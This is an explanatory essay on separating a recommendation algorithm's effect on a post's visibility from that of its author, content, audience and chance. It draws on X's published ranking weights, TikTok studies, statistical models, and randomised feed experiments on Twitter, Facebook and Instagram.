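# How much of a post's visibility is due to the recommendation algorithm, and how much to its author, content and audience

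## How a post gains visibility, and why the causes are hard to separate

A post's visibility is how often a platform shows it to people. Platforms usually count it in impressions (one impression is one showing of a post to one user), and video platforms publish a related figure, the play count. On most large platforms, a recommendation algorithm now chooses much of what each user sees, so a post's visibility depends partly on the algorithm. It also depends on the author's followers, the post's content, the time it was posted and luck. Researchers have tried to measure the algorithm's effect with statistical models of public data, randomised experiments, test accounts and simulations, but they disagree about which of these methods actually measures it.

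In *#TulsaFlop*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020) studied whether TikTok's recommender had spread videos urging people to book seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay away. Some of those videos drew far more plays than anything else their authors had posted. But TikTok publishes only a total play count for each video, so the researchers could not tell how many of the extra plays came from the For You feed (TikTok's personalised stream of recommended videos), from visits to the author's profile, or from other parts of the app, such as the Discover tab, which has its own recommendation algorithm. They called this the study's most important limitation.

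The count is also a rough measure because TikTok did not define it. Observers generally assume that it includes repeats, so 20 plays may come from two viewers who each watched the video ten times. Bandy and Diakopoulos asked for future work to model visibility using engagement (viewers' recorded reactions, such as likes, comments and shares), the date and time of posting, sounds, hashtags and the users mentioned.

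### Where people meet a post

A surface is a place in an app where posts appear. X, formerly Twitter, has two main timelines. Following contains only posts from accounts the user follows, while For you mixes those with recommended posts. X also recommends posts in Notifications, Explore, topic pages and email, according to X's *Our approach to recommendations*. Posts also appear in search and on the author's profile.

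The surface where someone plays a post, such as the recommended feed or a profile, doesn't reliably show whether the algorithm or the author brought them to it. A follower may see a post in For you, where the algorithm chose its position, but would have found it in Following an hour later. A stranger may visit a profile only because the recommended feed showed them an earlier post. A full breakdown of plays by surface would help a great deal but leave part of the question open.

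### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Recommended feeds work in broadly the same way across platforms. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the system cuts an enormous stock of posts down to a manageable set, estimates how likely the user is to react to each one, and sorts them by that estimate. Facebook's feed also starts with all the posts a user could see, which Meta calls an inventory. X is the best platform to examine in detail because it has published both its code and the numbers in its scoring formula.

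In the first stage, the algorithm gathers candidate posts. When Twitter released its code in March 2023, it explained that for each request the system pulled about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. Roughly half of the 1,500 came from accounts the user followed. A model estimated how likely the user and each of these authors were to interact, and the system included more posts from authors with higher estimates. To find the other half, from accounts the user didn't follow, the system looked at what the user's contacts and people with similar interests had reacted to. It also placed users and posts in some 145,000 overlapping communities of interest and searched for posts whose communities were similar to the user's.

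In the second stage, a neural network with about 48 million parameters predicted how the user would react to each candidate post. It used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate ten probabilities, including the chances that the user would like, repost or reply to it. The network treated all candidates the same way, regardless of their source.

The third stage turns the probabilities into one score by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results:

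score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and w is the weight given to that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the main 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The last stage sorts the candidates by score, applies filters and rules to keep the results varied, and mixes in advertisements.

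An invented example shows how much a post's rank can depend on the weights. For one viewer, the network predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for post A, and a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply for post B. If a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply has a weight of 13.5 and no other reactions count, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185 and B scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.1635, so A ranks higher in the feed. In August 2026 X published new weights, which, as Li and Gao note, cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the like weight still at 0.5, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.155, so B ranks higher even though the posts, their authors and the viewer are the same.

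The weights multiply a prediction about how one viewer will react, not the number of reactions a post has already collected. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an individual's reading of the August code, many people drew that conclusion by dividing the weight for a report by the weight for a like. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to matter.

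X has changed its system repeatedly, so any estimate of what "the algorithm" does there needs a date. PPC Land (2026) dates the second full release to 20 January 2026. In that version a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts reactions from the viewer's own history, and X (2026) reports having removed every hand-made feature. The predictions now include time spent looking at a post, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which carry negative weights. The August release added the code that affects a post's visibility in For you. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it also added a tool with which users can look up labels that may limit their reach. On JOPR's reading, the August system also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts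 between people who follow each other, and lifts an occasional post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. The numbers have changed again since. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in December 2026.

Published code still does not explain why one post reached the people it did. Narayanan, again writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, since releasing them would have violated users' privacy. X's May 2026 release includes a ranking model that anyone can run, but it is only a miniature stand-in. The researcher Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged the January 2026 code less transparent than it looks, because a trained model now controls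 the selection, whereas some preferences were visible in the earlier code.

Narayanan also warns that a higher score does not bring a proportional increase in reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but their reach could have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could have measured the gain.

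TikTok has disclosed less than X. Bandy and Diakopoulos, citing the company's 2020 description, report that likes, comments and shares count in a video's favour, and that language preference and device type also affect what TikTok recommends. If enough viewers respond well, TikTok may recommend the video to a much larger audience, regardless of who follows the author. Narayanan, citing TikTok's documentation, adds that watching a video to the end is a strong signal. Neither account gives the weights of these signals, so nobody outside the company can repeat for TikTok videos the calculation above for two posts on X.

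### Rival explanations for the same play count

Each of the factors usually credited for a post's success can bring it viewers through routes that involve no ranking, and can also change what the ranking algorithm does.

| Factor | Without the ranking algorithm | Through the ranking algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | They see the post in a following feed or on the profile | On X, followed accounts supply about half the candidates |
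| Content | Viewers watch it again or send it to friends | Higher predicted reactions push it up the feed |
| Posting time | More followers have the app open | Reactions arrive while the post is still new enough to be a candidate |
| Sound | People browsing videos with that sound come across it | Viewers who reacted to similar videos become likely targets |
| Hashtags | People searching for the tag find it | The tag is a clue to the topic before the post has any reactions |
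| Mentions | The person mentioned sees it and passes it on | That person's reaction feeds later predictions |
| Audience taste | People look for the subject themselves | The model learns the taste from past behaviour |
| Chance | Someone with a large following happens to notice it | The first few viewers happen to like it |

Video length may affect plays both directly and through the algorithm. Bandy and Diakopoulos observe that short videos loop more often, which adds plays without any recommendation. Narayanan suspects that short videos also do well on TikTok because people finish them, which raises the videos' standing with the algorithm. If a study finds that short videos get more plays, the difference may therefore combine both effects.

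The effect of an author's followers is hard to assign to either the author or the algorithm. In a purely algorithmic feed, Narayanan explains, the number of subscribers would be irrelevant, because the system would find an audience for each post from scratch. No platform works quite like that, and X's code is far from it, since following someone affects which posts become candidates and how they score. Content and audience taste are also hard to separate, because the network predicts how one viewer will react to one post. A clip of a chess endgame has a high probability of a like from chess players and a very low one from nearly everybody else, so its reach depends on whom the system shows it to first.

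Chance can also affect a post's reach. Narayanan's essay includes a simulation in which a post spreads twice through the same network, with every simulated user resharing at the same fixed probability both times. In one run the post reaches many more people than in the other, and it travels through a different part of the network. Content, author and algorithm are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference.

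### The engagement loop

All these factors feed into a loop. The algorithm shows a post to some users, a few of them like it, and those likes lead the algorithm to show it to more users, who may like it too. On a feed where videos start by themselves, each recommendation adds to the play count almost automatically, and plays and likes increase each other. In the system Twitter described in 2023, the more users in one of the 145,000 communities liked a post, the more strongly the system tied the post to that community, which made it more likely to consider the post for other members. Twitter also trained the ranking network continuously on users' reactions, which depended on what the network had shown them, and this created a second, slower loop.

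A little arithmetic shows what the loop does to the question of credit. Suppose 1,000 followers play a video. Each play has a probability q of producing a like, and for each like the ranking algorithm brings k further plays. Every play then leads on average to r = q × k more plays, and as long as r is below 1 the total comes to

total plays = 1,000 / (1 − r)

With q = 0.1 and k = 8, r is 0.8 and the video ends with 5,000 plays. Now take the causes away one at a time:

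- Without the ranking (k = 0), 1,000 plays remain, so 4,000 depended on the algorithm.
- With a video nobody likes (q = 0), 1,000 plays remain again, so the same 4,000 depended on the content and its audience.
- Without the followers there are no first plays and the total is zero, so all 5,000 depended on them.

The three contributions add up to 13,000 plays, but the video had only 5,000. Each figure is correct. The causes multiply one another's effects, and most of the plays needed all three, so there is no single correct way to divide the total among them.

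The loop also magnifies small differences. If the chance of a like rises from 10% to 11.25%, r becomes 0.9 and the total doubles to 10,000. Real audiences are less uniform than this, and q normally falls as a video spreads beyond the people who like it most. Still, Narayanan found similar behaviour when he simulated demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. Cutting the chance that users saw a post by 10% barely changed its reach, whereas a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. His point is that the effect is uneven, and he treats the particular numbers as unimportant. He attributes most effects that people blame on either users or algorithms to both together.

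### Counterfactuals, confounders and mediators

Three terms from the study of cause and effect come up in every attempt to get round these problems.

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same post had one thing been different. Suppose a video gets 50,000 plays, and would have got 8,000 if the platform had shown posts in chronological order. Measured against that alternative, the algorithm added 42,000 plays. Nobody sees both numbers for one video, so the 8,000 has to come from an experiment, a model or a guess. The algorithm's contribution also depends on the alternative. Compared with the same ranking under slightly different weights, it might have added almost nothing. Li and Gao make the same point about the parts of a recommender, that asking what one part contributes means asking what would have happened to the same content under a modified system.

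A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can make them look linked. During a cup final, for example, many people add the match's hashtag to their posts, and many are online looking for football. Posts with the hashtag get more plays, but the match may have drawn that audience, and the same posts might have done as well without the hashtag. The algorithm can also be a confounder. Li and Gao argue that if false news spreads faster than true news, researchers cannot tell from records of who shared what whether people prefer false news or the recommender gave it more exposure.

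A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a popular sound makes viewers more likely to like a video, and the extra likes bring extra recommendations. An analyst who compares only videos with 500 likes each will find that those with the sound get about as many plays as those without it. The analyst may conclude that the sound has no effect, but the comparison holds constant the likes through which the sound worked. Likes are also a difficult mediator to analyze because recommendations increase likes in turn. A video reaches 500 likes partly because the algorithm has already shown it to enough people.

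## The case for explaining visibility from measured features

Outsiders can't switch off a platform's ranking algorithm to see what happens, but they can collect public records of millions of posts, including each author's follower count, the posting time, the content and the reactions. Some researchers therefore build a statistical model that predicts visibility from everything they can measure, then look at what it fails to predict. If posts about some subject get more plays than the model predicts, the platform may be favouring that subject. There is no need to suppose such favouring if the model accounts for the extra plays.

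Researchers can model visibility from measured features after the event, without the platform's permission, using real posts and real audiences. They can also take several causes into account at once. Someone who credits the algorithm for a video's two million plays has ruled nothing out, whereas a researcher using a model has at least checked the obvious alternatives.

### The #TulsaFlop model

In June 2020 Trump's campaign manager announced more than a million ticket requests for the Tulsa rally. The fire department counted fewer than 6,200 people in the 19,000-seat arena. Bandy and Diakopoulos started from seven protest videos that a journalist had compiled and gathered others that used the same sounds and hashtags, for a total of 619 call-to-action videos by 616 users. For comparison they collected up to 500 recent videos from each user, bringing the dataset to 80,682 videos. Comparing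 users with themselves was sensible, since otherwise the Tulsa videos could look successful merely because popular people made them.

The Tulsa videos did better than the rest. Their median was 292 plays, against 155, and 30% of them passed 1,000 plays, against 15%. For 76% of users, the Tulsa video got more plays than their own median video, but usually not many more. The median gain was 90 plays, while the average was 9,606 because a few videos were enormously successful. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers got over 2 million plays for a Tulsa video and had never passed 100,000 with any other. Plays were just as uneven across the whole dataset, where the top 1% of videos got 76% of them.

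TikTok rounds any count above a thousand, so Bandy and Diakopoulos used rank correlation, which compares the order of the videos on two measures and ignores the exact numbers. A value of 1 means the same order on both, and 0 means no relation. Plays had a rank correlation of 0.86 with likes, 0.58 with comments, 0.52 with shares and 0.48 with the author's followers. The researchers took this as support for the common belief that a TikTok video's audience is determined case by case and not simply by the author's existing audience. But part of the 0.86 arises because more plays bring more likes.

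They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts:

expected plays = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆)

Each x is a fact about the video, such as its number of likes, and each b is estimated from the data. Raising an x by one multiplies the expected plays by e^b, which statisticians call the incident rate ratio. "Negative binomial" describes how actual counts vary around the expected one. A simpler model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but play counts vary far more than that.

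| Feature | Ratio per unit | What a larger change does to expected plays |
|---|---|---|
| Length, per second | 0.98890 | 10 seconds longer: × 0.89 |
| Likes | 1.00012 | 10,000 more: × 3.3 |
| Comments | 1.00212 | 100 more: × 1.24 |
| Shares | 0.99967 | 1,000 more: × 0.72 |
| Followers | 1.00001 | 10,000 more: × 1.1 |
| Tulsa video | 1.00633 | Tulsa rather than not: × 1.006 |

A ratio of 1.00012 per like compounds, so 10,000 extra likes multiply a video's expected plays by 1.00012^10,000, or about 3.3. That raises an expected 20,000 plays to roughly 66,000. For 100,000 extra likes, the factor is about 160,000, which is absurd, so the ratio can't hold across the whole range of videos. Most later models avoid this problem by using logarithms of the counts.

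The last row matters most for the researchers' question. With the other features held constant, a Tulsa video had 0.6% more expected plays than other videos, and this was the only ratio that was not statistically significant. Bandy and Diakopoulos concluded that the call-to-action videos' extra plays were associated with higher engagement, and that these videos got no systematic boost.

They found no special treatment of the subject among videos with the same likes, comments and shares, but those counts are themselves partly products of recommendation, and they still believed that TikTok's recommender had amplified some of the videos. They also warned against reading the ratios as each feature's contribution, because likes, comments and shares rise and fall together. Taken literally, the ratio for shares means that sharing a video reduces its plays, which contradicts TikTok's own account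 of its system.

### What an AUC of 0.93 means

Ling, Blackburn and colleagues (2021), in *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes*, asked more directly which features make a TikTok video go viral. Over a month in the spring of 2021, they recorded the 63 hashtags that TikTok promoted on its Discover page and collected the videos from a search for each one. They kept the 20 hashtags that had both popular and unpopular videos. For each hashtag, they labelled the ten videos with the most likes viral and the ten with the fewest non-viral, giving 400 videos in total.

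The researchers described each video by ten features. Six covered content and were coded by eye: the type of subject, how close the camera was, the point of view, on-screen text, emotion and style. Two covered the creator: a verified badge and a following of at least 10,000. The last two were the video's age and its use of generic or unrelated trending hashtags, which the researchers treated as signs that a creator was trying to exploit the recommender. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, separated viral from non-viral videos with an AUC of 0.93. The strongest single indicator was having at least 10,000 followers, which 90% of the viral videos' creators had, compared with 24% of the creators of non-viral videos.

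AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen viral video higher than a randomly chosen non-viral one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC therefore depends heavily on which videos are sampled, and Ling and colleagues sampled only from the extremes.

If a score has a correlation of 0.35 with the logarithm of likes across all videos, it accounts for about 12% of the variation. If both also follow a bell curve, the score correctly ranks a video from the more popular half against one from the less popular half 66% of the time. The 20 hashtags had 28,342 videos, or about 1,400 each, so each hashtag's top ten and bottom ten are roughly the outermost 0.7% at either end. The same score correctly ranks a video from the top group against one from the bottom group 93% of the time. An AUC of 0.93 on such a sample is therefore compatible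 with predicting very little about an ordinary video. The real features are cruder than a bell curve, so this calculation doesn't estimate how good the model was.

Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators may be less clear-cut for videos in the middle. They tested their classifiers on 70 new videos, 50 from links on Twitter and 20 from the top results for the hashtag #fyp, and got every one right. The logistic regression was only 83% accurate on the original 400, so the new videos were probably easier to tell apart.

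The study also cannot rank the algorithm against the creator. Models that used only creator features reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for content features alone and 0.71 for the "recommendation system" features alone. But that last group contains the video's age and hashtags, which creators choose. The dataset doesn't record what TikTok's ranking did, and a large following may have helped a video partly through its effect on that ranking.

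### The best current predictors

Engineers have since built much more complex models, mostly to forecast popularity for advertisers and platforms. They often judge these models by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. A model that predicts the average for every post scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MVP*, describe the winning entry in the video track of a 2025 popularity-prediction contest. Its inputs are close to a full list of what an outsider can collect:

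- the author's follower count, number of videos, total likes and average past popularity
- the hour and day of posting
- the category, language, location, length, resolution and music
- the tags, with the average popularity of posts that use them
- numerical summaries of the frames and the caption, produced by pretrained neural networks

The model predicted a logarithm of views per day, with an average error of 17.5%. For a video with 512 views a day, which scores 10 on this scale, that error is 1.75 points, or about 3.4 times too many or too few views. When the researchers removed the author features, the error rose to 30.1%. Removing any other single group of features raised it by less than one percentage point. But one of the author features is the average popularity of the author's earlier posts, which includes any effect the ranking algorithm had on those posts.

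The more recent system in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Seeing Further and Wider*, uses up to 100 frames of each video, its text and metadata, and a memory of past videos grouped by topic and popularity. It beat 11 rival methods on three datasets, but its squared errors were still 71%, 49% and 58% of those from guessing the average for every video. The 71% was on the largest dataset, of 19,307 videos, where the best rival's figure was 73%.

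These models may not capture enough of what is in the videos. Paekivi and Karjus (2026), in *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation*, tested something close to that. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro code about 9,650 TikTok videos by 30 Estonian brands and organisations on 77 variables, from the camera angle to the kind of conflict in the story. On accounts the model had never seen, follower count and video age alone gave an R² of 0.19 for likes and 0.11 for shares. Adding 75 of the content variables raised these to 0.27 and 0.16, which still left nearly three quarters of the variation in likes unexplained. The results varied a good deal with the choice of held-out accounts. The coding was also uneven, as human annotators mostly agreed with each other about sound and camera work but hardly at all about the more theoretical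 categories.

Predictions of a post's popularity improve when the model also uses early replies. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, combined a post's text, images, timing and author's follower count with its early replies on Bluesky and Reddit. On Bluesky, their model's error in predicting likes fell from 1.26 with the post alone to 0.95 after 20 minutes of replies. In the Reddit community r/Futurology, it fell from 5.0 to 2.75 after three hours. The language models they tested on Bluesky, whether prompted or fine-tuned, did worse than this purpose-built network.

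Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call it "peeking" to predict a post's later success from its early success. This is a good way to forecast, but it reveals little about the algorithm's part, because the feed has already helped to produce the early replies.

### From "unexplained" to "algorithmic"

Even the best models leave a lot unexplained, and one could attribute the remainder to the algorithm, as Corsi (2023) does in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*. After Twitter began supplying impression counts to researchers in January 2023, Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change over two weeks. The study compares tweets that linked to websites with low credibility ratings with tweets that linked to highly rated ones. To compare tweets with similar engagement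 and follower counts, Corsi sorted them into 16 groups, using four levels of each measure, and drew 1,000 random samples balanced across the groups. On average, the low-credibility tweets got 19.2% more impressions on COVID-19 and 95.8% more on climate change. Corsi interprets this gap as amplification by the recommender.

The gap could have other causes. Most of it came from the group with the highest engagement and the most followers. That group has no upper limit, so an account with a modest following can be matched with one that has millions. Readers may also engage less often with links from fringe sites, so tweets with those links would need more impressions to get the same engagement, whatever the algorithm does. The matching also ignores the wording, the pictures and how topical the story was. Corsi accepts that engagement and followers may not cover everything that affects impressions,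 but argues that adding many more variables would leave too few comparable tweets.

Even complete information about every post would not fully explain its visibility, because chance plays a part. In the classic demonstration, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up an online music market with 14,341 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers randomly assigned these people to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. All eight worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, so they could differ only through chance, such as who arrived early and what they happened to like.

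A song's share of downloads differed a lot between worlds, and by more than it did between random halves of the people who saw no download counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed people an inverted version of the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

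The effects of luck and the algorithm are hard to separate neatly. In the original study's first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, participants who saw download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which is in effect a very simple ranking algorithm. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second experiment. The page layout also changed, so the sorting may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the engagement loop, which magnifies small early differences.

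Martin and colleagues tried to work out how much a perfect model could explain. They divide success into "skill", meaning every stable quality of a post and its author, and "luck", meaning all the rest. If S is a post's success and q its skill, the highest R² that any model can reach is

R² = 1 − E[Var(S | q)] / Var(S)

The numerator is the average variance in success among posts with equal skill, and the denominator is the variance among all posts. The fraction is 1 if success varies as much among posts with equal skill as among all posts, which makes prediction impossible. It is 0 if posts with equal skill always do equally well, in which case a perfect model would predict every post's success correctly.

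The researchers first tested models on 852 million tweets containing links, all from February 2015. Models that used only content features, including how well the same link had done before, had an R² below 0.05. Models that used only four basic user features, such as follower count and account age, reached nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received in the past raised R² to 0.42. The highest R², 0.48, came from the 183 million tweets for which they had every feature. Past retweets alone did almost as well as all the features together, so the researchers doubted that more features would help much.

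Then they simulated tweets spreading through a network of 7 million users, where each person who received a tweet passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. This time the forecaster knew exactly who had posted and how contagious the tweet was. When all tweets were equally contagious, the highest possible R² was about 0.93 at realistic settings. When contagiousness varied by 15% from tweet to tweet, it fell to 0.60. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge had a similar effect. The simulation is much simpler than Twitter, and the exact limits depend on its assumptions. But it contains no ranking algorithm, so an analyst who credited the unexplained part to an algorithm would be wrong about between 7% and 40% of the variation.

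The opposite mistake is to treat a small remainder as evidence that the algorithm did little. Imagine a platform that shows each post to all the author's followers and then to three strangers for every follower. Impressions always equal four times the follower count, so a regression on followers fits perfectly. An analyst who attributed only the remainder to the algorithm would conclude that it had no effect, although it supplied three quarters of the impressions. Every post in a public dataset has gone through the same ranking system, so the system's effects are in the estimated ratios for followers, length or posting time as well as in the remainder. The size of the remainder therefore doesn't measure how much the algorithm did.

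### The modellers' reply

Even if most of this is right, a model that forecasts single posts poorly can still predict what typically happens to posts of a certain kind. The music experiment and the simulations concern single posts, but the useful questions are often about groups. The luck that affects each video should largely cancel out over thousands of them. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier Twitter model by Bakshy and others, which Martin and colleagues describe. It explained only about a third of the variation among individual retweet cascades, but its predictions matched the average sizes with an R² of about 0.98.

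The modellers can also make a smaller claim. #TulsaFlop asked whether TikTok had treated one group of videos differently from others that had the same measured features. It did not need to estimate how many plays the algorithm had supplied in total, because the algorithm's background effect does not bias the comparison as long as it is the same for both groups.

However, averaging evens out chance slowly when a few posts get most of the attention. If 1% of videos get 76% of the plays, the average for a group of 619 may depend on about six videos. Corsi's COVID-19 comparison began with about 2.1 million tweets, but low-credibility tweets still did not come out ahead in nearly 16% of the samples. For climate change the figure was about 2%, so chance is a much weaker explanation there.

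Unmeasured content is a harder problem because its effects do not cancel out. If tweets that link to dubious sites are on average more sensational than tweets that link to reputable ones, and the model doesn't include sensationalism, then collecting ten times as many tweets will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The best response is to measure more content features. Ling and colleagues coded 400 videos by hand, while Paekivi and Karjus used a language model to code more than twenty times as many in far greater detail. If a gap in visibility shrinks every time modellers add a content variable, it probably comes from content. If the gap remains after they add 75, favouritism becomes more plausible, though a variable they haven't measured might still explain it.

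## The case for comparing the same users under different feeds

An experiment can avoid the problem of unmeasured content. Suppose a platform gives a different feed to some of its users, chosen at random. Both groups can see the same posts by the same authors on the same day, and because the choice was random, the groups have on average the same tastes, friends and habits. If a post reaches 20% more people in one group than in the other, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the feed caused the difference. This approach defines the algorithm's part in a post's visibility as the effect of changing the algorithm, so researchers have to change the algorithm to measure it.

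This approach also avoids dividing credit among causes that multiply one another's effects. In the earlier example, the video got 5,000 plays with ranking and 1,000 without it. An experimenter would report that ranking multiplied the video's plays by five, without deciding how much of the total to credit to the followers or the content.

### What a measure of amplification has to specify

In April 2023, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, complained that people used the word "amplification" constantly, even in legislation, without agreeing on what it meant. They proposed the term relative algorithmic amplification for a change in how content is distributed under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. They set five requirements for measuring it:

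1. Define the content. The amount of "fake news" on a platform depends heavily on the definition, so researchers should publish their instructions to human raters, or the accuracy of the software that sorted the posts.
2. Define the baseline, which might be a chronological feed, a random selection of posts or last year's version of the recommender. None of these is neutral, and comparing several algorithms is better than comparing two.
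3. Use impressions as the outcome. Users have little control over which posts appear in their feed, whereas likes and shares depend more on the users themselves.
4. Separate the algorithm's effect from that of user behaviour.
5. State the time horizon, because users, authors and rival platforms all respond to a new algorithm, and they don't do so at once.

Stray and colleagues consider the first three fairly easy and the last two hard. Changing the algorithm changes how people behave, since users learn how a feed works and may develop new tastes from it. Their new behavior then changes what the feed shows them.

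The usual measure is the amplification ratio:

A = (V₁ / N₁) / (V₀ / N₀)

V₁ is the number of impressions a post gets among the N₁ users with the ranked feed, and V₀ is the number it gets among the N₀ users with the baseline feed. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and keeps 1,000 of them on a chronological feed as a holdout. A post gets 2,000 impressions in the holdout and 27,000 among the other 9,000 users. That is 2 impressions per user in the holdout and 3 per user in the ranked feed, so A is 1.5, an amplification of 50%. If everyone had used the chronological feed, the post would have got about 20,000 impressions instead of 29,000. In this example, an amplification of 50% therefore means that the ranking added about 9,000 impressions, or 31% of the total, not half.

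### Twitter's holdout

Twitter ran an experiment of this kind for years. When it introduced its ranked Home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed tweets and retweets from followed accounts, newest first. Another random 4% got the ranked timeline and served as the comparison group. Twitter randomly added new accounts to the experiment as people created them, and each account stayed in its group permanently. The company did this for business reasons, to compare its ranking with an unchanged baseline. By June 2020 the old-timeline group contained 11,617,373 accounts and the ranked group 46,470,596, though only about 12% of the accounts in the two groups logged in on a given day.

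The main study of this experiment is by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*. All six authors had worked for Twitter or been its paid consultants. They identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, and counted the users in each group who saw the legislators' tweets between 1 April and 15 August 2020. A user had "seen" a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second in the Home timeline. For each day and country, the researchers calculated

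amplification = ((R + 1) / (4H + 1) − 1) × 100%

Here R is the number of users in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets that day, and H is the number in the holdout. The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large, and the added 1s prevent division by zero when nobody in the holdout saw any of the tweets. If 4,800 ranked users and 1,000 holdout users saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 4,801 / 4,001 − 1, or 20%.

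Every major party reached more people on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one, and some had an amplification of over 200%, which means more than three times the audience. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained significantly more than the largest mainstream left-wing party, while in Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives had an amplification of 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives had 176% and Labour 112%. Leaving out top government officials didn't change the pattern, and neither governing nor opposition parties had a consistent advantage. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

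Huszár and colleagues then calculated each politician's amplification separately. It ranged from below zero, for politicians whose tweets reached fewer users on the ranked timeline, to 400%. They compared the parties this way in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and found no significant link between a politician's party and their amplification.

These results can both be right because audiences overlap. The formula counts people, and a person who sees tweets from two Conservatives in a day counts once for the party but once for each politician. Here is an invented case with two parties of two politicians each, where the ranked group and the holdout are the same size:

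| | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each politician's audience, chronological | 100 | 100 |
| Each politician's audience, ranked | 200 | 200 |
| People who see both politicians, chronological | 0 | 0 |
| People who see both politicians, ranked | 0 | 150 |
| Party's audience, chronological | 200 | 200 |
| Party's audience, ranked | 400 | 250 |
| Party's amplification | 100% | 25% |

All four politicians have an amplification of 100%. The ranking showed each politician in party X to new people, but mostly showed both politicians in party Y to the same enthusiasts. As Huszár and colleagues note in their supplement, very active politicians with large audiences can also dominate a party's figure, whereas the individual comparison gives a little-known backbencher the same weight as a party leader. When individual figures vary widely within a party, a moderate difference between parties could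 easily go undetected.

The party figures therefore help show how many people come across a party at all, but they don't help much in guessing how much the ranking helped one of its members. They also don't explain why the right gained more. The ranking favoured tweets that it predicted users would react to, so the difference could come from how each party's audience reacted or, as the researchers suggest, from the parties' different strategies on Twitter.

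The study's analysis of news shows why the first requirement matters. The researchers took about 100 million tweets linking to 6.2 million articles and grouped them by the political slant of the source, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, partisan sources were amplified more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had distinctly low amplification, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little. The tweets and feeds came from the same experiment, so the difference in results came from the choice of labels.

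### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta on a similar comparison, published as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They assigned a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds instead of the default ones. On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's algorithms reduced the visibility of both relative to a chronological feed. On Facebook they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, which the default algorithm made more visible. Corsi's matched comparison of tweets suggested the opposite for low-credibility sources, but it covered a different platform and was not an experiment.

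The users with chronological feeds also spent much less time on the platforms. This complicates any measure that counts people or impressions, since someone who scrolls longer sees more of everything. Twitter's ranked timeline also kept people on the site longer, so longer visits may explain part of the amplification that every party received. They are less likely to explain, on their own, why one party gained far more than another.

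### Two feeds for one person

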